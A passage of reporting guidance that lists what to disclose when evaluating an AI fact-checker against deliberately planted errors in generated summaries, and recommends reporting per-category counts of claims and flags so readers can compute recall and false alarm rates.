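- the generator's name and version, and the full prompt that produced the faults
- the definition of each category, with examples, and the policy on inferences
- how many claims the evaluators planted, relabelled and discarded in each category, and how well the people labelling them agreed
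- the checker's name, version, full instructions and cut-off, including anything it was told about the number of errors
- whether the generator, the checker and any model used as a filter are related
- the number of claims and flags in each category, not just percentages, with margins of error that allow for several claims coming from one summary
- the verdict on each claim, so that other people can compare checkers or apply a different policy
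- for any prediction about production, the assumed mixture of claims and the evidence that the checker's rates apply there

If space is short, the most important results to report are the numbers of claims and flags in each category. Unlike a single accuracy figure, these counts let a reader work out the recall, the false alarm rate and their margins of error, and redo the calculation for a different mixture of claims.
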